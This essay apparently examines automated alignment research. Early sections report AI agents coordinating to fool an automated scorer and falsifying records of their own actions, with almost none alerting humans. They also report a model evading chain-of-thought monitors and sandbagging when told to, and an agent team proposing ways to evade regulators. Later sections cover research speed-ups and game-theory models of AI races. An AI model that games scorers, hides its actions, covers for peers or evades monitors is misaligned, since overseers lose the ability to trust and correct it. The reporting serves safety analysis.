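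METR had another AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, including about 60 for which this was the main motive, but METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. Some agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contained small tests of this.

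Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but only a few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. Most carried on, including one that gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it." Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, but METR found none that did. This is discouraging for the hope that copies of an AI researcher will report one another's misconduct.

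These agents come close to scheming, since they planned, cooperated and tried to hide what they had done. But they were hiding it from an automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. The agents also wrote their plans quite openly in their chains of thought. They were trying to get a passing score, which is what developers train models to do, so this looks more like reward hacking on a very large scale than the pursuit of a secret aim. It also happened under unusual conditions, with impossible tasks and large budgets, and about 95% of the agents were running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

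That is only partly reassuring for automated alignment research. The most successful experiments so far have relied on automated scorers, and agents that go to such lengths to fool a scorer threaten the research even if they have no further plans. Some also risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the other agents, so a developer cannot assume that agents with separate tasks will try to improve only their own scores.

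The days before the attack show how bumpers could fail. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation. It fixed the flaw that had let agents take over the shared system, switched to a fresh copy and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents were leaving one another messages again, because they were as inclined to cheat as before. Bowman's method requires developers to find and treat the cause of a warning sign, which is much harder to do in three days than fixing a flaw.

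METR's investigators also faced a version of the circularity problem. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more material than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents were running. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a deliberately innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them but say they could not rule it out. They also say they could not have done the investigation in that time without it.

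In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, writes that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers, but was surprised by the scale of their cooperation and by the falsified records. She calls the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier, though the percentage is hard to interpret because she gives no scale for it. Her more specific worry is that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and bring later models into it. She thinks these agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information helped. Both could be right, since an agent could do what Cotra fears without wanting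 power.

### When the model's reasoning is harder to read

METR could identify the agents' goals because the agents had written them down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that this kind of evidence was getting weaker. Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

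OpenAI found this mostly by telling the model to evade, so it is good evidence of what Astra can do but weak evidence of what it is inclined to do. One more worrying sign, reported by Transformer, is that the model seems more likely to hide incriminating information when it suspects that someone is watching. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But according to Transformer, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve, without writing anything down, mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, and a good deal of bad behaviour needs less thought than such problems do.

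This weakens part of the case for bumpers. Bowman argued that a misaligned model would struggle to evade every check, partly because it could not do much more silent reasoning than 2025 models if design trends continued. OpenAI says the decline has little or nothing to do with recurrent depth, a new technique that lets a model do more computation before it writes each word. A commentator in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* doubts this. The cause matters because a developer could drop one technique much more easily than it could give up everything else that makes models more capable.

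OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If a monitor noticed 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of another's, the second would get half as many flags even if both behaved equally badly. Nothing in OpenAI's findings suggests that detection fell this much in ordinary use, and Astra did better in other alignment tests. Still, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not rely on the chain of thought.

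### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Developers usually assess one agent at a time, but an automated research programme would be more like a company. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles and messaged one another. The study came out of fellowship programmes, including Anthropic's. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents advised a client on a business problem based on a real US enforcement case, where the most profitable answer was also harmful. The other two tasks involved writing software.

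The teams did better than single agents on the business goal in all twelve tasks and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, and scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team running the same model proposed finding customers in poor areas, refinancing their loans automatically, and taking steps to keep regulators from looking too closely. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

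Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, did that job without considering the purpose of the whole plan. And agents that ignored ethics sometimes stopped answering colleagues who raised concerns, or left them out of later conversations. A safety assessment could go wrong in the same way. One agent might check the code and another the statistics, while the only agent that asks whether the tests could detect a misaligned model gets no reply.

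None of this is evidence of scheming, because the teams were pursuing the goal their client had set. The study was also about business ethics, which may be a poor guide to how agents do research. The effect varied a great deal between models. It was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in this kind of work, so better training may help. Models from other companies did worse on ethics to begin with, but the difference between teams and single agents was smaller.

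The finding does expose a gap in the bootstrapping plan, which assesses Agent 1 and then puts many copies of it to work. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. The similarity between copies of one model may make this worse. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* says of a smaller experiment with coding agents that if one agent would take a bad action, the others would too. A developer would therefore have to test the group it intends to run, which for a programme of 1,000 agents could cost nearly as much as the research.

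## Comparing the speed of safety research with the speed of capability research

Testing a group of 1,000 agents takes time, as do the other checks that the bootstrapping plan depends on. Meanwhile, the developer may be using other copies of the same agents to build a more capable model. AI speeds up both safety and capability research, so a developer can rely on the plan only if safety research keeps pace.

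Suppose that without AI, a company would need a year to build its next model and a year to learn how to make it safe, so the safety work would be ready in time. If AI makes both jobs four times faster, each takes three months and the safety work is still ready in time. But if AI makes building the model six times faster and the safety work only twice as fast, the model is ready after two months, when only a third of the safety work is done.

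Speeding up safety and capability research equally also causes problems. Legislators and outside auditors don't work four times faster when a company does, and some faults appear only after people have used a model for months. A company that replaces its model every three months will learn less from each one.

### Which kind of research AI is likely to speed up more

AI agents have so far done their best research when their results could be scored quickly, which is possible more often in capability research than in safety research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run more efficiently. They expect it to help less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes more. So some capability research is also slow to check,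 but this is probably true of a larger share of alignment research.

Capability researchers can also recover from most failures by trying again, and their successes help fund more research. A better model earns more revenue, which buys more chips for building the next one. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. Safety work has a weaker version of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that these practices sometimes attract customers too. But few customers can tell whether a model is better aligned than another, while they notice at once if a model writes better code.

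Safety research might still keep up, partly because much of it involves writing code and running experiments, and so benefits from the tools developers build for capability research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024, and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. This skill is as useful for checking safety papers, such as those on honesty, as it is for checking capability papers, such as those on training efficiency.

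Safety experiments also often need little computing power. The agents that worked on ten known failures trained each model for about half an hour. Capability researchers need much larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, with final training runs using the rest. If AI labour becomes plentiful while chips stay scarce, capability researchers may spend more of their time waiting for chips than safety researchers do.

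Finally, developers could choose to put most of their AI agents on alignment for a few months. No company could do this with its human staff, because most employees trained for other jobs.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose AI makes 90% of capability work and 60% of alignment work ten times faster, and leaves the rest as slow as before. These percentages are invented. Alignment has the lower one because it includes more fuzzy judgements that people would still have to make. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

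1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Capability research now takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the time it used to, so it is about 5.3 times as fast. Alignment research takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the time, so it is about 2.2 times as fast. If each job used to take a year, the new model would be ready in a little over two months and the alignment work in five and a half.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows that when one part of a job gets much faster, the other parts soon take up most of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

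The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Capability speed-up | Alignment speed-up | Capability ÷ alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| AI does its share of both jobs 20 times faster instead of ten | 6.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| AI speeds up 80% of alignment work instead of 60% | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Twice as many people do the alignment work that AI can't speed up | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
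| Scarce chips limit AI's help to 60% of capability work | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The share of work that AI can't speed up matters most. Even infinitely fast AI would make alignment research only 2.5 times as fast in this example, because people would still need 40% of the original time. Making AI faster at the work it already does widens the gap between safety and capability research, because AI can speed up a larger share of capability research. A developer that wants safety research to catch up would do better to use AI for more of it or assign more people to the work AI can't speed up.

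Adding people is harder than it looks from the table, because there are few experienced alignment researchers and two people can't always make a difficult judgement in half the time. The formula also holds only if AI does the work properly. If agents finish an alignment study in a tenth of the time but reach the wrong conclusion, they haven't sped up safety research.

Alignment research would instead pull ahead if chips were so scarce that AI could speed up only half of capability work, because capability research would then go only 1.8 times as fast. Anyone who claims that safety research must fall behind therefore needs evidence about how much of each kind of work AI can speed up.

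### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses the nonprofit Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude led 26% of the research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% and worked fully autonomously on none of it.

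Epoch designed the scale, but Anthropic applied it, using Claude for much of the work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including messages between staff. Claude investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high.

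The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If those tasks used to take 26% of the researchers' time and Claude made them ten times faster, research as a whole would be only about 1.3 times as fast as before.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. This was also the company's own measurement. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and its chief scientist called for an industry slowdown the same day. The figure shows that agents do a great deal of work at OpenAI, but an agent's day could contribute much more or much less to the research than a person's.

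METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is more useful because it is about results and comes from outside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If these figures are right, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. The formula above gives this result if AI made about half of capability work ten times faster, so the 90% in the example describes a possible future rather than the present.

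The estimate surprised some people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. Those using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because few people took part.

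The amount of code is an equally poor guide. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He says some of his colleagues disagree.

None of these figures shows how much faster alignment research has become. METR's estimate is based on tasks that are easy to check, and Infobae reports that METR warned this might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic's index combines all its AI research. The company could make the index far more informative by reporting safety and capability tasks separately, as it already does for computing power.

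### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A twofold speed-up might level off or lead to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, two of them at METR, examine whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms. Against this, improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The model describes each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

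*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements, *b* is the effect of AI's capabilities on that rate, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities. With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*, the total is 0.8, so making the algorithms 1% better raises the rate of new improvements by only 0.8%, and percentage growth slows down. If AI became more useful to researchers and *b* rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.04 and growth would speed up.

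Cunningham and colleagues measure how capable AI models are with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%.

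They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but that the 9% has been rising. Two of them, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper predates METR's estimate for Anthropic, but that estimate doesn't settle whether progress is now accelerating by itself, because a company whose computing power keeps growing can double its pace without a self-sustaining loop.

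Rising revenue could strengthen the loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the effect of economic growth on research spending in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and it starts with software research already fully automated. Anthropic says it has not fully automated any part of its research.

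The distinction between narrow and broad capabilities may be the most important part of Cunningham and colleagues' paper for safety research. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, and at other work that is easy to verify, without improving much at anything else. The paper applies this to the economy, where progress inside AI companies might do little for output elsewhere. Similarly, AI could keep speeding up capability research while getting little better at judging whether the resulting models are safe. Those models might be less dangerous if being bad at broad tasks also made them bad at taking control from people, but a system with superhuman programming skills could do a lot of harm without good judgement.

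Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI progress to come in spurts. Suppose a company's software uses its chips at 50% efficiency. AI might improve that quickly, but the gains must stop once efficiency has doubled. Safety researchers could use the slower periods to catch up, unless the previous spurt had already produced a model that was too dangerous.

### What developers spend on safety

A developer can partly offset a difference in speed by giving safety research more people and computing power. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving that much and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. When Leike resigned that month, he said his team had sometimes struggled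 to get computing power. OpenAI did not publish how much the team received, so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall until people who knew about it started talking.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised computing power would soon have become a small share of its total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year. If OpenAI's computing power had grown at the same rate, 20% of what it had in mid-2023 would have been about 0.6% of what it had three years later. A promise to spend a fixed share of each year's resources would avoid this decline.

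Anthropic has published figures, but only for one week in July 2026. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety, and that the share was about 12% for research driven by AI. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

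Anthropic cautions, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. The 6% therefore doesn't measure safety's share of the company's effort, and safety researchers could be a much larger share of the staff. The difference in computing needs may also explain why safety's share is higher for AI-driven research. If people direct the largest training runs themselves, leaving those runs out would raise safety's share even if no one had given it priority.

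Companies also use computing power to monitor their agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI gave the 20% figure for its new monitoring in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. That is a substantial amount of computing power for a company in a race, but it goes toward controlling current models rather than learning how to align the next one. If OpenAI counted monitoring as safety spending and Anthropic didn't, their totals would not be comparable.

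In the worked example, alignment research is also limited less by computing power than by the work that people still have to do. Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea of how thinly companies spread their employees' attention. Mint reports that the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Its monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a further automated check, and passed about 50 of them to people. Having people review so few might be enough if the automated checks are good, but those checks are also AI systems.

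### Whether companies would put their AI to work on alignment

A developer might have AI systems capable of excellent alignment research and use them mostly for something else. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, expects this to happen. He notes that AI companies already employ many human researchers, but only a small minority of them work on alignment. If it would make sense for most human-level AI systems to work on alignment, he argues, it should make sense for most of the human researchers to do so now.

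Companies could answer that today's models aren't dangerous enough to justify this, and that they will change their priorities when the danger grows. Dickens would find that answer more convincing if they weren't already behaving recklessly. He also expects companies to keep using the commercial excuse. The first company to build human-level AI may be only a few months ahead of the next, so it will say it can't spare its AI from capability research, and it could keep saying so until its models are too powerful to control.

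The way companies divide human staff between safety and capability research is an inexact guide to how they would divide AI labour, because it partly reflects who is available to hire. A company can't easily turn a chip engineer into an alignment researcher, but it can move a thousand copies of a model from one task to another in an afternoon. It could also move them back just as quickly if it fell behind a rival.

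The best reply to Dickens came from a reader who argued that companies may not need to change their priorities. If a company spends 5% of its resources on alignment now and still does when it has human-level AI, the reader wrote, those resources will accomplish far more because the AI doing the work will be more capable. Alignment research might then keep pace with capability research. It could even progress faster than capability research if a shortage of computing power slowed capability research more. The reader accepted that this might not be enough, and thought that a pause of even a few years at that point would massively improve the chances of success.

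This reply is right that the share doesn't have to rise, but only if AI speeds up alignment research at least as much as capability research. In the worked example, AI speeds up capability research 2.4 times as much. For alignment research to keep up, the company would have to spend about 12% of its resources on it instead of 5%, assuming the extra people and agents are as productive as the first ones. That is still far less than the majority Dickens has in mind. But the company would have to move agents to alignment just when they could be helping it stay ahead of its rivals.

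Outsiders may be able to see which of them is right, because Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. If the share of AI-driven research devoted to safety rises as Claude leads more of the work, that will be evidence against Dickens. If the share stays the same, Anthropic will need to show that its alignment research is speeding up as much as its capability research. None of its published measurements shows this yet.

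## Working out whether rivals would slow down unaided

A company that moved half its AI agents from capability research to alignment would fall behind any rival that didn't. It might still move them if it expected the rival to do the same, or if it was afraid enough of what would happen otherwise. Economists study such choices with game theory, working out what each party would do given what it expects the others to do. Their models help them identify the conditions under which rivals would slow down without outside help, but can't predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do.

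### Why two companies may race when both prefer restraint

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives their profits in invented units, with the company's own profit first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Company races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If the rival holds back, the company earns 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, the company earns 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. So it races either way, and so does the rival. They end up with 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

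Now suppose that if either company races, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that destroys both companies' profits. Expected profits then fall by 40% in every outcome except mutual restraint.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 6, 6 | 1.2, 4.8 |
| Company races | 4.8, 1.2 | 2.4, 2.4 |

A company now does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, but it still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race, because the disaster may happen whatever it does. Even if the chance of disaster is 99%, racing against a racing rival is worth 0.04 and holding back is worth 0.02. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a situation like this the "suicide region", in which players race however large the catastrophe would be.

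The answer changes if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% with one company racing and 75% with two. If a company's rival is racing, then racing too is worth 1 and holding back is worth 1.2. Each company would then hold back, regardless of what it expected the other to do.

Both tables also assume the companies have realistic expectations. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that a company that believes it will win might prefer a race to restraint. In the first table, the 4 that each racer earns could be an average of 8 for the winner and nothing for the loser. A company that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning then expects 6.4, which is more than the 6 from mutual restraint. Both companies can believe this at once, although at least one of them must be overestimating its chances.

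### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

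The model's third factor is enmity, which also runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in this model affects every team and is worth zero to each.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, an enmity of 1, and full knowledge of each other. The leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because above that a rival that took no precautions would overtake it. The chance of disaster is therefore 80%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity to 0.5 would double the leader's safety level to 0.4, because the other team would no longer give up all precautions to overtake it.

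Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five cuts the best team's average lead from one third to one sixth. With an enmity of 1, this raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. *Racing to the Precipice* reports that extra teams and enmity have the largest effect when risk-taking matters more than skill.

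Surprisingly, information increases the risk of disaster. If neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 in this example, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can add some precautions and still have a fair chance of winning, while a team that knows its lead is 0.02 must give up almost all of them. Teams that know they have a large lead can be safer, but on average this doesn't offset the added risk in close races.

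These results depend on each team choosing how careful to be only once, with no chance to change its mind after seeing what its rival does. That assumption might suit a secret project with a single deadline, but AI companies release models every few months and revise their plans in between.

### When companies can watch each other and respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing as fast as it can). A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1.

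There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies face a hazard, meaning a yearly rate of disaster, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

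A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both companies advance together, each one's profit grows at *α* − *β*. Companies value future profits less than present ones, discounting them at a rate *r*.

Suppose that *r* is 0.2, *α* − *β* is 0.1, *g* is 0.5, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ* (lambda). Two companies start level at the threshold. If they pace, which here means moving at exactly the speed of safety, they face no danger and their profits grow half as fast as they could. As a multiple of its current yearly profit, each company is worth

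1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1 ÷ (0.2 − 0.05) ≈ 6.67

If both race forever, their profits grow twice as fast but may end at any moment, and each is worth

1 ÷ (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1 ÷ (0.1 + *λ*)

At a hazard of 0.03 a year, racing is worth 7.69 and both companies prefer it to pacing. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. Above that, both companies prefer pacing. At 0.10, for example, racing is worth 5.

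The developers may race anyway. Whether they do depends on *α* and *β* separately. Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, that divide the possible hazards into three regions. If *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15.

| Hazard a year | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Low: below 0.05 | They race. Permanent pacing breaks down. |
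| Middle: 0.05 to 0.15 | They may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| High: above 0.15 | They can pace, and always racing is no longer a stable outcome. |

Both cutoffs come from what a company gives up by slowing from full speed to the speed of safety. It loses half a unit of capability a year, which costs it 15 percentage points of profit growth. If it slows down alone, it bears the full 15 points. If its rival slows down too, it avoids losing the 10 points that the rival's extra speed would have taken from it, so the net cost is 5 points. Slowing down together is therefore worth it if that removes a hazard of more than 5% a year.

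In the low region, a company abandons pacing because racing guarantees it at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, and this is more than pacing would give it.

In the middle region, a company breaks away if it expects its rival to. Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and one company keeps to the speed of safety while its rival races forever. The rival takes both above the threshold, so the careful company faces the same danger as if it had raced, but makes less profit. The careful company is worth about 2.86, compared with 5 if it had raced too. As in the second payoff table, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

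Companies can sustain pacing in this region if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. A company that breaks away then gets 5 instead of 6.67, provided its rival notices immediately.

In the high region, a company that is ahead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Staying at the threshold keeps both companies safe until the rival catches up, and avoiding a hazard of more than 15% a year is worth more than the lost growth. But a company that is level with or behind a racing rival can't lower the danger by slowing down.

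The leader also has to let its rival catch up, because in Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the company behind always races until it draws level. Real boards would probably find this the hardest part to accept, but trying it may do the leader little harm. In one example from the paper, a leader with a small lead waits for its rival, finds that the rival keeps racing, and then races too. It ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

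Starting late makes pacing harder. Suppose the hazard is 0.10 and both companies are already above the threshold, so they would have to pause while safety caught up. They would face the hazard throughout the pause, without any growth. If they are more than about 1.15 units above the threshold, the pause would last more than 2.3 years, and both would rather keep racing. So a company might be willing to slow down when its models are only slightly too capable, but unwilling later when they are far more dangerous.

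Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies give up less by matching its speed. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06. In the earlier example, where AI sped up capability research far more than alignment research, alignment research moved about 0.41 times as fast as capability research. With *g* at 0.41, the cutoffs rise to 0.059 and 0.177, so companies would have to fear disaster more before they slowed down.

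### What hidden capabilities do to restraint

A threat to race works only if companies notice when a rival speeds up. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may not know how far a company has got. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag before a new capability becomes public. During the lag, a company can race while its rival still believes both are going slowly.

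With *g* at 0.5, a company that races undetected for a year gains a lead of half a unit of capability. It keeps this lead permanently, because both companies move at full speed once the racing is detected. The longer detection takes, the larger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat. The table applies the paper's formula to the numbers from the worked case.

| Hazard a year | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
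|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | None |
| 0.06 | 6.25 | About 8 months |
| 0.08 | 5.56 | About 2.2 years |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | About 4.1 years |
| 0.12 | 4.55 | About 6.8 years |

Pacing is therefore most fragile when the companies barely prefer it. The lag matters only in the middle region of hazard, because pacing fails at a lower hazard however open the companies are and can last at a higher one despite any lag.

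Whether four years is plenty of time depends on how fast everything else moves. If profit growth, discounting and the hazard were all five times as high, every lag in the table would be a fifth as long. The 4.1 years would become about ten months, and the 8 months about seven weeks.

The paper may also understate the problem. It treats a model as harmless until release, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model. A company racing in secret could expose its rival to a danger the rival can't know about.

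Openness therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but hurts in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, because companies can do different things with the information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how close the race is and then make a single decision, so a team with a narrow lead has a reason to drop its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival is still pacing and can respond if it stops. Two companies that published their capabilities without intending to pace might learn only that they were nearly level, and race harder.

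### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure why companies race. The model follows three companies from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share fixed. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it reaches the more advanced AI earlier.

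When the companies race, they put 50% of their computing power into capability research and take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a single rule that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added together. For a racing company the hurdle is 8.3% a month, which has three parts:

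- **Discounting (0.25%).** A company prefers to have its profits a month earlier. This is the only part that remains when all the companies follow one rule.
- **Harm to others (0.50%).** Each of the three companies bears only a third of the losses that its own research may cause. It therefore needs a month of delay to remove three times as much danger, which raises 0.25% to 0.75%.
- **The contest (7.5%).** Arriving sooner takes some of the chance of winning from rivals. In the model, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

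These shares apply to one company's decision about one more month. Gan also calculates how the chance of catastrophe would change if each pressure disappeared.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each company counts all the harm from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 6% |

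Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but if companies already take into account all the harm they cause, removing it closes only the remaining 39%. Neither figure is the contest's true share, because the contest and companies' disregard for some of that harm multiply each other's effects. The average of the two figures is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

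The 7.5% rests on an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The contest therefore accounts for all racing that discounting and harm to others can't explain, including any that happens because real companies overestimate their chances or distrust a particular rival. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a period shorter than about 13 months, or a chance of catastrophe below about 12%, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

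One company slowing down alone achieves fairly little here. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals might speed up in response to a small cut.

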